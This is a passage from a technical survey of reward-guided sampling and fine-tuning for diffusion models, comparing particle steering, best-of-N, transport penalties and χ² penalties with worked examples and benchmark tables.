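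The same mismatch appears in models that generate discrete symbols by filling in masked positions. In a small example from *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025), the sampled distribution differs from the tilt for every w > 0. The difference is slight at w = 1 and clear at w = 15.

*Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (2025) proves that guidance produces more high-quality samples, without assuming that the data form a Gaussian mixture. This is compatible with the negative results, because guidance can increase the share of good samples without reaching the correct share. In the two-point example with q₀ = 0.1, guidance raises the share of the better output from 10% to 55%, but the correct share is 86%.

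### Separating the method's error from other errors

When a steered sampler produces the wrong distribution, the cause may be the steering rule, the learned network, or an inner step that has not converged. In small examples, we can tell these causes apart by replacing any part with its exact version.

McDonald and Bartlett do this for the exact linear rule. In their 4×4 Sudoku test, described earlier, the sampler covered the valid grids evenly when it used the exact average but not when it used the network. The rule is therefore correct, and the network causes the bias.

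A subtler error appeared with the 9×9 puzzles. The sampler generates the reward as an extra coordinate along with the grid, so each output includes a label for whether the grid is valid. In one version, the share of outputs labelled valid followed the theoretical curve, but the share that were actually valid levelled off near 60%. A user without a separate checker would have thought the sampler was working. Most of the failures were within 10 of 324 bits of a valid grid.

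Bruna and Han test tilted transport on a mixture of 25 Gaussian clusters, for which the exact posterior is also a Gaussian mixture. The clusters have variance 1 and random weights. Their centres form a 5 × 5 grid with spacing 8, repeated across all coordinate pairs to reach 20, 40 or 80 dimensions. They measure error with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of samples after projecting both onto random lines. For scale, moving every sample to a neighbouring cluster in 20 dimensions would give an error of roughly 5.

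They first measured every direction, with noise up to 20 times larger in the worst direction than in the best. Plain Langevin dynamics worked only when the measurements were precise. With tilted transport added, it was also accurate when the measurements were weak, but less accurate between these extremes, as their theory predicts.

The condition for the guarantee is harder to meet when some directions are unmeasured. The next table shows the average errors in that case. The baseline is Langevin dynamics when 90% of directions are measured, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that moves between clusters more easily, when there is a single measurement.

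| Measured directions | Dimension | Baseline | With tilted transport | Transport from an exact start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 4.21 | 2.32 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 40 | 4.09 | 2.45 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 80 | 4.40 | 2.75 | 0.02 |
| One | 20 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| One | 40 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 0.13 |
| One | 80 | 2.98 | 2.77 | 0.11 |

For the last column, Bruna and Han drew the starting points from the exact formula for the transformed problem and then ran the diffusion sampler. The errors almost disappear, so the transformation is sound and nearly all the remaining error comes from sampling the transformed problem, which still has several clusters. With 90% of directions measured, the method improves substantially on the baseline, although results varied widely between random instances (2.32 ± 2.42 in 20 dimensions). With a single measurement, the improvement is much smaller than the variation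 between instances.

### The two penalties on one mixture

Even a perfect sampler produces quite different outputs under the two penalties. Moitra and colleagues illustrate this in their May paper with the base distribution ½N(−2, 0.7²) + ½N(2, 0.7²) and the reward r(x) = −0.15(x−2)², which is highest at x = 2.

Under the KL penalty with λ = 1, both clusters remain. The left one keeps about 11% of the probability and shifts slightly, from −2 to −1.49, while the right one stays at 2 with 89%. Under the Wasserstein penalty with λ = 0.15, the proximal map sends each base sample y to 1 + y/2. The right cluster stays at 2, and the left one moves to 0 and keeps half of the probability. The base density at 0 is only about 3% of its peak, so half of the outputs lie where the base model rarely produces samples.

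| Distribution | Mean reward | KL divergence from p | Squared W₂ distance from p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.27 | 0 | 0 |
| KL target, λ = 1 | −0.26 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| Wasserstein target, λ = 0.15 | −0.32 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Each target is closer to the base distribution than the other when measured by its own penalty. The two values of λ aren't matched for strength, so the small difference in reward doesn't favour either penalty. Lowering the Wasserstein λ to about 0.126 matches the rewards. The left cluster then moves to 0.18, where the base density is still only about 4% of its peak, so unequal strength doesn't explain the contrast between the targets.

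The example favours KL in one respect, because in one dimension any sample that moves gradually from one cluster to the other has to cross the gap. With images, there might be a route through realistic intermediate pictures, but the proximal map does not depend on p, so nothing makes it follow that route.

### From small examples to large models

A single counterexample refutes the general claim that guidance samples from the tilted distribution, and more training or computing power can't make that claim true. But we can't use these examples to predict the size of the error in an image model, or even its direction, since guidance goes too far in Chidambaram and colleagues' mixture and not far enough in Pfrommer and colleagues' mixture. Image models also differ from these examples because they have learned scores and far more clusters, and their reward is often another neural network.

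Pfrommer and colleagues tested their prediction about diversity on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model. They chose prompts whose images split almost evenly between two types without extra guidance, such as a subject facing left or right. Under their theory, stronger guidance should favour whichever type the model generates from zero noise. Because zero noise often gave badly distorted images, they used noise without its coarse patterns instead. With 512 starting noises per prompt, the share of the predicted type rose with guidance strength, but some images of the other type remained even at high strength.

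## Experiments on image models: steering at sampling time and what the scores show

Most experiments on large image models have no known target to compare against, so they judge steering by scoring the finished images. They usually steer with one score and evaluate with another. A common steering reward is ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences that rates how well an image fits its prompt. A common held-out test is GenEval, which has 553 prompts such as "a photo of a frisbee above a truck" and uses automatic detectors to check whether each image has the right objects in the right number, colour and position.

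### Best-of-N and reweighting

Best-of-N is the baseline to beat, and its output has a simple exact description. Let F(x) be the share of base outputs with a lower reward than x. If there are no ties, the best of N independent outputs has density N·F(x)^(N−1)·p(x). This is a tilted distribution with log F in place of the reward and N − 1 in place of 1/λ. Its KL divergence from p is

log N − (N−1)/N,

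whatever the model and the reward. For N = 4 this is 0.64 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms), for N = 8 it is 1.2, and for N = 1,000 it is 5.9.

Reweighting instead targets the user's λ. It needs roughly exp(KL) draws to be accurate, by the rule that Bruna and Han cite, so a target 10 nats from p requires about 22,000. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) reports 11.5 seconds per image for SDXL, a 2.6-billion-parameter text-to-image model, on one A100 processor. At that speed, a single reweighted image would take about 70 hours.

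The rule gives only an order of magnitude, and it underestimates the number of draws needed when a few rare outputs have much of the target's probability. In the earlier two-point example, the good output had a base probability of 1% and a target probability of 36%. The KL divergence is about 1 nat, so the rule gives about three draws. But reweighting 4 draws produces the good output only 4% of the time, and reweighting 16 produces it 12% of the time. Getting close to 36% takes about a thousand draws.

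### Particle methods

Particle methods select during generation instead of waiting for finished images. Singhal and colleagues describe a general version called Feynman–Kac steering, after a formula in probability theory:

1. Start k particles from independent noise and run the base sampler to the next checkpoint.
2. For each particle, estimate how good the finished image will be. The cheapest estimate is the reward of the predicted clean image.
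3. Turn the estimates into weights. One choice is exp((new estimate − previous estimate)/λ), which favours particles whose estimate has risen.
4. Draw k particles with replacement in proportion to the weights. This drops weak particles and copies strong ones.
5. Continue with fresh noise, so that the copies diverge, and repeat from step 2. The last weight uses the true reward.

As the number of particles goes to infinity, the samples converge to the tilted distribution for any intermediate estimates, provided that the weights along a run multiply to exp(r/λ), up to a constant. Poor estimates only increase the number of particles needed, but the hardness proofs show that this number can be exponential.

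One round of selection among k particles multiplies the probability of any kind of output by at most k, so best-of-4 can make a rare kind of image at most four times as likely. With four intermediate rounds and a final pick, four particles can make it up to 4⁵ = 1,024 times as likely, and sixteen particles up to about a million times. Repeated selection can therefore raise the probability of rare images much more than best-of-N for nearly the same computation, but only if the estimates identify the right particles early.

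Copying also reduces variety. Even if all the weights are equal, any given two of four particles share a parent with probability 1/4 in each round. After four rounds, two surviving particles come from the same starting noise 68% of the time. With sixteen particles, this falls to 23%.

Some methods select more greedily. At every step, SVDD draws several candidates for the next state, picks one based on its estimated reward, and continues from copies of it. CoDe makes this choice only once per block of steps, so it needs fewer reward evaluations.

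### Does repeated selection beat best-of-N?

In their main image experiments, Singhal and colleagues steer with ImageReward, four particles and λ = 0.1. The base model already uses classifier-free guidance, so p here is the guided model's distribution. Their weights depend on the highest reward estimate a particle has reached so far, and a final weight corrects for using that maximum. They report the score of the best of the four finished images. This suits a user who wants one good picture, but the convergence theorem doesn't cover it, because with infinitely many particles the best one would maximize the reward instead of following the target distribution.

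On four Stable Diffusion models, Feynman–Kac steering beat best-of-4 on GenEval by 0.3 to 2.2 points. *GLASS Flows*, *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) and *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the comparison while testing their own improvements. The next table shows GenEval scores in percent. HPSv2 is another model of human preferences.

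| Experiment | Reward | Unsteered | Best-of-N | Feynman–Kac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, SDXL, 4 particles | ImageReward | 55.7 | 63.5 | 64.9 |
| Gourabathina and colleagues, SDXL, 4 particles | ImageReward | 54.0 | 63.0 | 61.4 |
| *GLASS Flows*, FLUX, 8 particles | ImageReward | 63.2 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
| *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 4 particles | HPSv2 | 62 | 63 | 62 |
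| *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, FLUX, 4 particles | HPSv2 | 62 | 65 | 66 |

With one image per prompt, a score near 60% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so none of the gaps between the last two columns is convincing on its own. Even together, they are not evidence that the basic particle method reliably beats best-of-N on GenEval. In the SDXL result of Singhal and colleagues, best-of-4 alone achieves 85% of the improvement over unsteered sampling.

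Both methods did better in that experiment than SDXL fine-tuned on human preferences, which scored 58.1, though they generate four images for every one they return. Singhal and colleagues also find that a steered model with 0.8 billion parameters outscores SDXL and samples faster, taking 9.1 seconds against SDXL's 11.5. However, the steered model used two processors and SDXL used one. On a single processor, it takes 17.4 seconds.

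The published rewards also allow a rough check of how close four particles come to their nominal target. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average ImageReward is 0.37 without steering and 0.89 for best-of-4. If rewards for a given prompt are roughly Gaussian, this gap implies a standard deviation of about 0.5, or a variance of 0.25. Tilting a Gaussian raises its mean by its variance divided by λ. At λ = 1 the target should therefore average about 0.62, close to the particles' average of 0.58.

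At λ = 0.1, the setting used for the main results, the same calculation puts the target 12 nats from p, with a mean reward of 2.9. ImageReward scores don't go above 2, so the Gaussian fit fails that far from p. Still, the true target's mean is almost certainly well above the 0.89 that the four particles reached. At this setting, λ mainly controls how strongly the algorithm selects for reward, and the algorithm can't reach the tilted distribution it nominally targets.

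Repeated selection clearly outperforms best-of-n when the desired output is rare and partial outputs already reveal it. Singhal and colleagues show this by steering a text diffusion model toward toxic language, as a way to find dangerous behaviour before release. The classifier used for steering flagged 0.3% of texts from the unsteered model, 3.7% with best-of-8, and 69.7% with eight particles. Matching that last rate with independent draws would take a few hundred texts for each one kept. The eight-particle method instead took 6,400 classifier calls per run, because at each of 50 checkpoints it filled in the unfinished words of every particle 16 times and scored the results.

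### Cheaper random transitions

Modern image models usually generate deterministically, because this gives better images in few steps. Particle methods can't use deterministic sampling directly, since two copies of a particle would stay identical. They use a sampler that adds fresh noise instead, which lowers image quality. On FLUX with ImageReward, best-of-8 scores 71.8 on GenEval with deterministic sampling and 65.3 with the stochastic sampler. This loss is larger than any gain from the basic particle method.

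*GLASS Flows* produces random transitions with deterministic sampling. To move from a noisy state to the next checkpoint, it draws fresh noise once and then runs a short deterministic generation that ends at a random next state. Throughout this inner run, the state at the last checkpoint and the inner state are both noisy versions of the same clean image. A suitable weighted average of the two contains all their information about the clean image, so the pretrained network can handle both in a single query, at a lower noise level.

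Suppose the two readings have independent noise with variances 4 and 1. The best average gives them weights 0.2 and 0.8 and has noise variance 0.8. For a network trained on √(1−σ²)X + σZ, the input has this noise-to-signal ratio at σ = 0.67, so the algorithm rescales the average and queries the network at that noise level. Combining the readings this way uses the same completing of the square that makes linear tilts exact.

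The method lets the user choose how strongly the noise at one checkpoint correlates with the noise at the next. The results below are for FLUX with ImageReward as the reward, and every row uses eight particles and 400 network evaluations.

| Transitions | Reward, best-of-8 | Reward, Feynman–Kac | GenEval, best-of-8 | GenEval, Feynman–Kac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stochastic sampler | 1.16 | 1.19 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
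| GLASS, imitating the ordinary transitions | 1.33 | 1.37 | 71.8 | 68.2 |
| GLASS, correlation 0.4 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 71.9 | 74.3 |

Each row holds the sampler fixed and changes only the selection, so it isolates the effect of the particles. In the last row, particles improve both scores, and the same holds for the three other rewards in the paper, with GenEval gains of 0.8 to 2.3 points. In the middle row, they raise the reward but lower GenEval, again with all four rewards. The benefit of particle steering therefore depends on a tuning choice between two versions of GLASS, both of which would leave the base distribution unchanged if the network were exact.

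### Better estimates of the finished reward

Early in generation, the predicted clean image is a blurry average, so a judge may not be able to count the objects in it. At each checkpoint, Gourabathina and colleagues instead generate a preview from every particle, a rough finished image made in a few coarse steps, and score it with ImageReward.

Their method, TrailMix, also sets λ separately for each prompt, using the weakest steering that brings the weighted average of the preview scores up to a chosen level. With four previews scoring 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and a level of 1.2, this gives λ ≈ 0.58 at the first checkpoint. If the unweighted average already reaches the level, the reward has no influence. In the ideal case, the result is the distribution closest to p in KL divergence among those whose average reward reaches the level.

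The comparison covers more than ten methods on two models, with evaluators that play no part in the steering. For SDXL, with 100 denoising steps, the main results are:

| Method | GenEval | Rare combinations of objects | Network evaluations | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54.0 | 55.4 | 200 | 1 |
| Best-of-4 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 800 | 4 |
| Best-of-8 | 69.2 | 62.7 | 1,600 | 8 |
| SVDD, 4 candidates | 56.2 | 58.3 | 794 | 396 |
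| Feynman–Kac, 4 particles | 61.4 | 60.0 | 800 | 24 |
| TrailMix, 4 particles | 69.4 | 69.0 | 928 | 12 |

The third column reports scores from a benchmark of unusual prompts, with images rated by the language model GPT-4o. TrailMix ties with best-of-8 on GenEval with 42% fewer network evaluations and scores clearly higher on rare combinations. The pattern is the same on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. With only two particles, TrailMix did worse than both best-of-2 and Feynman–Kac steering, but with 16 it roughly matched what they achieve with 64. TrailMix differs from Feynman–Kac steering in both its previews and its choice of λ, so the comparison doesn't show which helps more.

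*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* trains a network to score noisy states directly. It joins the early layers of the diffusion model, which can already process noisy images, to the later layers of a reward model, choosing the pair of layers whose features match best after a linear map. It then briefly trains the combined network on unlabelled images to predict the clean image's reward from a noisy version. With CLIP as the reward model, the whole procedure takes about 10 hours on one processor. HPSv3, a larger preference model, matches human choices 85% of the time on clean images, and its stitched version matches them 84% of the time at half noise and 76% at 90% noise.

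The stitched network learns the average reward, not the value function. Both rank states in the same order when steering is weak. If the remaining reward is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the value function is m/λ + v/(2λ²), so at small λ the variance matters more than the mean. At λ = 0.1, a state with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5 has value 20.5, while a state with a certain reward of 1 has value 10. The network ranks the second state higher because its average reward is higher.

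Because the network takes little compute to run, each particle can try several next steps and keep the best one. The resampling weights don't correct for this extra selection, so even infinitely many particles would not reproduce the tilted distribution. Still, with HPSv2 as the reward and four particles on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval rises from 62% to 69%, and the held-out ImageReward score rises from 0.93 to 1.10. GenEval rises by two points on both the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.

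*Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true value function by training an additional network that turns a noisy state and fresh noise into a random finished image in one step. Averaging exp(r/λ) over N such images and differentiating gives the steering correction, and the error disappears as N grows. In small tests with known answers, on a mixture of Gaussians and on handwritten digits with prescribed proportions, DPS produced too much of the dominant cluster, while the new sampler approached the correct proportions with larger N. The paper proves a convergence rate, but its constant grows exponentially with the dimension.

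On ImageNet photographs, a single steered sample with N = 1 had a higher average reward than best-of-1,000, with over 100 times fewer network evaluations. The test used one class (tabby cats), one prompt and three preference models as rewards. Best-of-1,000 is 5.9 nats from p, so this is a large gain in reward for so little computation. But it is weak evidence that the method samples the target correctly. With N = 1, the correction is the gradient of the reward of one random completion, and in the Gaussian example of Dandapanthula and Boffi that rule overshoots the target and gives a higher reward than correct sampling would.

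Another approach selects the starting noise. Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Ψ-Sampler*, draw it from a Gaussian reweighted by exp(r(x̂)/λ), where x̂ is the clean image predicted from pure noise. FLUX has 65,536 noise coordinates, and ordinary Langevin steps fail there. A step of size ε inflates the variance of each coordinate from 1 to 1 + ε²/4, and over so many coordinates the usual accuracy check then rejects nearly every move. Yoon and colleagues use the step

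x′ = [ (1 − ε/4)·x + (ε/2)·∇r(x̂)/λ + √ε·Z ] / (1 + ε/4),

which keeps the variance at exactly 1 when there is no reward. For an exact diffusion model, this selection would achieve nothing, because the prediction from pure noise is the same for every starting point. It can work because many current models have gone through further training that makes their early predictions sharp. Yoon and colleagues report the best results on the steering reward in three tasks (object layout, object counts and aesthetics), and results on held-out rewards that match or beat the alternatives.

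### Over-optimization and lost diversity

Steering toward a narrow reward can raise that reward while lowering other scores. In *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, DPS steers Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium toward a higher CLIP score, which measures how well image and caption match. The CLIP score rises from 28.9 to 33.0, but all four other scores fall: ImageReward from 0.95 to 0.50, the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 4.80, HPSv2 from 0.283 to 0.246, and PickScore, another preference model, from 22.6 to 21.5. Using the stitched network for the gradient makes these drops only slightly smaller. When HPSv2 is the reward, the stitched network's gradient improves all the other scores, with ImageReward reaching 1.22.

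Selection can have the same effect. On the same model with an aesthetic reward, Feynman–Kac steering raises the aesthetic score from 5.34 to 5.46 and lowers GenEval from 62% to 55%. Part of this drop probably comes from the stochastic sampler. Choosing the best of four images by HPSv2 raised HPSv2 only from 0.282 to 0.284, so the candidates were probably worse than the unsteered baseline's images before selection. The middle row of the GLASS table doesn't have this problem, because best-of-8 and the particles use the same transitions there.

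Potaptchik and colleagues found no such damage. Steering with HPSv2 gave higher PickScore scores than best-of-1,000 did, and vice versa. But both models predict human preferences for generated images, and they may make the same errors. In the toxicity experiment, a held-out classifier flagged 57.3% of the steered texts, while the classifier used for steering flagged 69.7%. Without steering, the held-out classifier flagged more texts than the other did. Some of the gain was therefore specific to the steering classifier, but most of it was real.

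The loss of diversity is partly a side effect of copying. Singhal and colleagues measured how much the four images for one prompt differ in their CLIP features. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, this measure falls from 0.318 without steering to 0.164 at λ = 1 and 0.087 at λ = 0.1. By the Gaussian estimate above, the target at λ = 1 is only about 0.13 nats from p, so correct samples should be almost as varied as unsteered ones, and the drop more likely comes from shared ancestry. A user who needs four different images can run the algorithm four times and keep one image from each run, which takes four times the compute.

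### Measuring the distance to the target

*Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether steered images follow the tilted distribution, which a higher reward does not show. It compares them with a reference sample from that distribution, obtained by reweighting a large number of unsteered images.

In their setting, the true reward takes too much compute to use during steering. For the image test, a large vision-language model serves as the true reward, and the sampler uses only four rewards that take less compute: CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore. Their method, MARTINI, learns a weighted sum of the four from 32 images that the true reward has scored. When steering is weak, the target for such a substitute lies about v/(2λ²) nats from the true target, where v is the variance of the substitute's error. Halving λ then roughly quadruples this distance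 for the same v.

The next table shows averages over seven pairs of an ImageNet class and a prompt. Energy distance compares two sets of images by the distances between their features. The reward gap is the difference between the average true reward of the steered images and that of the target.

| Method | Energy distance to target | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.068 | 7.5 |
| SLOP, an earlier way to combine rewards | 0.120 | 2.0 |
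| ParetoFlow, another | 0.089 | 5.4 |
| Equal weights | 0.060 | 2.7 |
| Best single reward | 0.050 | 2.6 |
| MARTINI | 0.032 | 1.3 |

SLOP closes almost three quarters of the reward gap, but its images are further from the target than unsteered ones. MARTINI halves the distance. The scores are favorable to every method because Sargood and colleagues used the same energy distance to choose each method's steering strength. A user without the reference could not do this.

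These targets are also close to the base distribution. A tilt changes probabilities only through the reward, so the KL divergence between target and base equals the divergence between their reward distributions. Sargood and colleagues estimate this divergence at about 0.7 nats, roughly that of best-of-4. They left 12 of the 19 combinations out of this comparison because the effective sample size after reweighting was too small for at least one version of their method. As in the tests by Karczewski and colleagues, a direct check is possible only where reweighting already works.

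### Why good scores do not contradict the hardness proofs

The hard instances are much further from the base distribution p than these image targets. In the PARTITION example with 100 integers and only two solutions, the target is 69 nats from p, while best-of-8 sampling moves the distribution 1.2 nats. If the model gets a prompt right half the time, steering it to produce only correct images moves the distribution just 0.7 nats, and SDXL satisfies 54% of the GenEval prompts without steering.

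A method can also improve its benchmark score while failing on many prompts. TrailMix raises SDXL to 69%, which leaves almost a third of the prompts unsatisfied. The hardness proofs concern the worst case, so they do not limit the average score over a fixed list of prompts. A sampler that always returned the same correct picture for each prompt would also get full marks on GenEval, so the benchmark does not test whether different kinds of correct image appear in the right proportions.

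How well intermediate states predict the final reward matters at least as much as distance. The toxic texts were rare, but eight particles were enough to find them because a half-finished text already shows whether it is turning toxic. In principle, sixteen particles with 25 rounds of perfect selection could solve even the PARTITION example, since 16²⁵ equals 2¹⁰⁰. But the PARTITION proof shows that choosing which particles to keep is hard in the worst case. Images are usually easier because the layout of a scene appears long before its details, and a judge can often score it from a preview.

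Steering achieves little in GenEval's object-position category. Unsteered SDXL places objects correctly for 6% of these prompts, best-of-8 for 14%, and TrailMix for 17%. If every prompt had the same 6% chance, selecting a correct image whenever one appeared among eight samples would reach 39%. Either ImageReward often scores an incorrect image above a correct one, or SDXL almost never generates a correct image for most of these prompts. A better reward model would solve the first problem. In the second case, extra particles help only if some early state is already likely to lead to the right arrangement.

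## Training experiments that change the closeness penalty

The studies in this section retrain the model instead of steering it during sampling. They are relevant because they test different closeness penalties on large image models, while nearly all sampling-time experiments aim for the KL target.

In September 2026, Mammadov and colleagues trained image models with a transport penalty. They call the results Wasserstein-tilted flow maps.

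### A transport cost built from the pretrained model

A deterministic sampler starts from noise z at time 0 and follows a velocity field,

dx/dt = b_t(x),

until it reaches a finished image at time 1. This usually takes tens or hundreds of network evaluations. A flow map is a network that jumps from the state at any time directly to the state at any later time, so it can generate an image in one evaluation.

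To make z end at a different output y, one can add a push u_t to the velocity. Mammadov and colleagues define the cost of pairing z with y as the smallest total push that achieves this:

c(z, y) = min ½ ∫₀¹ ‖u_t‖² dt.

The cost is zero if y is the image that the pretrained model generates from z. The penalty is the lowest average cost over all pairings of noise with outputs.

They rejected the plain W₂ penalty in two forms. Measuring W₂ from p gives a map that moves finished outputs, so generation would require running the base model and then the map. Measuring W₂ from the noise distribution gives a single model, but that penalty doesn't use anything the pretrained model has learned. The first objection is about convenience and doesn't show that the target is bad.

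The new cost does produce a different target, as a Gaussian base shows. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Suppose p has mean 0 and standard deviation s in some direction, and the state at time t is (1−t) times noise plus t times data. Its variance is then s_t² = (1−t)² + s²t². Dividing the state by s_t cancels the pretrained motion, so moving the finished output by Δ requires ∫ u_t/s_t dt = Δ/s. The integral of 1/s_t² is π/(2s), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a minimum cost of

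Δ²/(πs).

The penalty is therefore large for moving an output in a direction in which p hardly varies. The same displacement gets a penalty 100 times as large for s = 0.01 as for s = 1, while the squared Wasserstein distance is the same for both. In the digit example, the plain proximal map turned the black background gray. The new penalty should help there, because the background pixels barely vary under p. The KL divergence depends on s even more strongly, since shifting the Gaussian by Δ gives Δ²/(2s²).

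As with the proximal map, the optimization splits into separate problems, here one for each noise vector z, and the solution to each is the y that maximizes r(y) − λc(z, y). (Mammadov and colleagues' λ is the inverse of the λ used here.) Equivalently, we can find the push u_t that maximizes the final reward minus (λ/2)∫‖u_t‖² dt. At every state, the best push is 1/λ times the gradient of the highest value of that difference achievable from that state onward.

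The training algorithm estimates this gradient with a few jumps:

1. Jump from random noise to the state x_t at a random time t.
2. Jump to a random later time and measure the current push there, which gives an unbiased estimate of the remaining cost.
3. Jump to the finished image and compute its reward.
4. Differentiate the reward minus the estimated cost with respect to x_t, and train the velocity at x_t to equal the base velocity plus the resulting push.

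A second loss keeps the jumps consistent with the changed velocity. Mammadov and colleagues prove that ideal training can only settle at the optimum. The theorem assumes unlimited data, smooth functions and a sufficiently flexible network, and it doesn't bound the training time.

### Outputs with equal reward

A KL tilt multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that depends only on its reward. If outputs a and b have the same reward, their factors are equal, and the target q satisfies

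q(a)/q(b) = p(a)/p(b)

for every λ. Transport does not have this restriction. Suppose a model produces 40% purple images, 30% red and 30% blue, and the reward is 1 for red and blue and 0 for purple. A strong KL tilt produces red and blue equally often. If purple images are cheaper to turn red than blue, transport can move all of them to red, for a split of 70% to 30%.

Under a KL penalty, the target keeps exactly the base model's mix of images at each reward level, which protects qualities that the reward doesn't measure. A transport target can change that mix, which may improve or worsen the results depending on the reward.

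Mammadov and colleagues compare the exact targets for the KL and transport penalties in one dimension. The base is N(0, 1), and the reward is a smooth bump of height 1 and width 2.25 centred at K. With λ = 1/7 for both penalties, the average reward at K = 2 is 0.878 for KL and 0.946 for transport. At K = 5, where the base model averages 0.116, it is 0.297 for KL and 0.553 for transport. They conclude that transport helps most when high-reward outputs are rare under p.

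But the same λ does not produce equally strong steering under the two penalties. At K = 5, lowering the KL weight from 0.14 to about 0.09 also gives an average reward of 0.55. The comparison doesn't test the new cost either, because s = 1 for this base. The cost is then Δ²/π, which is the ordinary squared Wasserstein penalty with a rescaled λ.

### Reward and diversity on image models

The text-to-image experiment fine-tunes TiM-T2I, a pretrained flow map, with HPSv2 as the reward. It includes two established training methods, Adjoint Matching and Flow-GRPO. Adjoint Matching trains toward the KL target by treating steering as a control problem for a sampler with random noise. Flow-GRPO uses reinforcement learning, generating groups of images and making those that score above their group's average more likely. Each method was allowed about 48 GPU-hours. The table shows results with 50 sampling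 steps. Diversity is the average squared distance between images for the same prompt, measured with DreamSim, a network trained to imitate human judgments of visual similarity.

| Model | HPSv2 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.274 | 21.58 | 0.997 | 0.281 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.303 | 22.06 | 1.210 | 0.250 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.357 | 22.75 | 1.380 | 0.210 |
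| Wasserstein-tilted flow map | 0.398 | 22.87 | 1.416 | 0.217 |

The transport method has the highest score on all three rewards. Its gain over the base model is about 50% larger than Adjoint Matching's on HPSv2, the reward used in training, but only about 10% larger on PickScore and ImageReward, which were not used in training. All three training methods reduce diversity, though the transport method reduces it slightly less than Adjoint Matching does.

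The trained model also works with very few sampling steps. With four steps, it scores 0.401 on HPSv2, and the base model scores 0.255. The other two methods would need a separate round of training to become this fast.

The second experiment fine-tunes a flow map for ImageNet classes at 256 × 256 pixels, with up to 40 GPU-hours per method. It adds two other methods built on flow maps. The first is the fine-tuning version of Potaptchik and colleagues' meta flow maps. The second, variational flow maps, trains a one-step generator together with a network that adapts the generator's starting noise.

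| Model | Steps | HPSv2 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 250 | 0.218 | 19.45 | −0.252 | 0.841 |
| Adjoint Matching | 250 | 0.243 | 20.26 | 0.005 | 0.453 |
| Meta flow maps | 250 | 0.291 | 19.83 | 0.544 | 0.379 |
| Variational flow maps | 1 | 0.307 | 20.91 | 0.860 | 0.482 |
| Wasserstein-tilted flow map | 1 | 0.319 | 20.24 | 0.612 | 0.482 |
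| Wasserstein-tilted flow map | 250 | 0.330 | 20.45 | 0.718 | 0.460 |

The transport method again leads on the training reward, but variational flow maps do better on both held-out rewards. Diversity falls by more than 40% relative to the 250-step base model in every case.

The transport method's clearest advantage is that it takes less compute to train. In the text-to-image experiment, it reached Adjoint Matching's best HPSv2 score with 47 times less compute, and Flow-GRPO's best score with 280 times less. These figures leave out the compute needed to obtain a flow map, which someone with only an ordinary diffusion model would not already have. Flow-GRPO uses only the reward's values and not its gradient, which makes it slower but lets it work with rewards that have no gradient.

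### Whether the comparison isolates the penalty

We can't tell from the experiments how much of the improvement comes from the penalty, because the transport method also replaces random sampling with deterministic jumps and estimates gradients differently. In the text-to-image runs, its learning rate was 50 times that of Adjoint Matching and 10 times that of Flow-GRPO, and each method trained a different number of parameters. A cleaner test would change only the penalty, keep the same flow map and optimizer, and compare diversity at equal reward. Mammadov and colleagues varied λ for their own method and found that reducing it fourfold raised HPSv2 by 0.023 and lowered DreamSim diversity by 0.022.

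The image experiments also depart from the theory. The exact gradient in step 4 carries the reward's gradient at the finished image back through the flow map to x_t. For images, Mammadov and colleagues skip this and apply the gradient at the finished image directly to x_t. After 800 text-to-image training steps, this shortcut did better than the exact gradient on both HPSv2 (0.395 vs. 0.377) and diversity (0.195 vs. 0.163). But the optimality theorem doesn't cover the shortcut, so the trained models may be far from the transport target, and their scores are evidence more for the training recipe than for the penalty.

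### How a χ² penalty changes the weights

Write ρ(x) = q(x)/p(x) for the weight of an output. KL is one of many penalties of the form E_p[f(ρ)] with a convex function f, namely the one with f(ρ) = ρ log ρ. The χ² penalty uses f(ρ) = ½(ρ−1)² instead. Li, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-Based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, derive its target as follows:

1. Maximize E_p[ρr] − (λ/2)·E_p[(ρ−1)²], subject to ρ ≥ 0 and E_p[ρ] = 1.
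2. Where ρ is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives r − λ(ρ−1) − μ = 0, where μ is a constant that enforces E_p[ρ] = 1. Hence ρ = (r−τ)/λ with τ = μ − λ.
3. Where this formula would be negative, the constraint ρ ≥ 0 makes the weight zero.

The solution is therefore

ρ(x) = [r(x) − τ]₊/λ,

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers by zero and τ is the threshold that makes the average weight 1. If λ is larger than the gap between the average and the lowest reward, nothing reaches zero and the weight is simply 1 + (r − average r)/λ.

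Take four equally likely outputs with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let λ = 1. The threshold is 2/3.

| Reward | Probability under KL | Probability under χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 1 | 9% | 8% |
| 2 | 24% | 33% |
| 3 | 64% | 58% |

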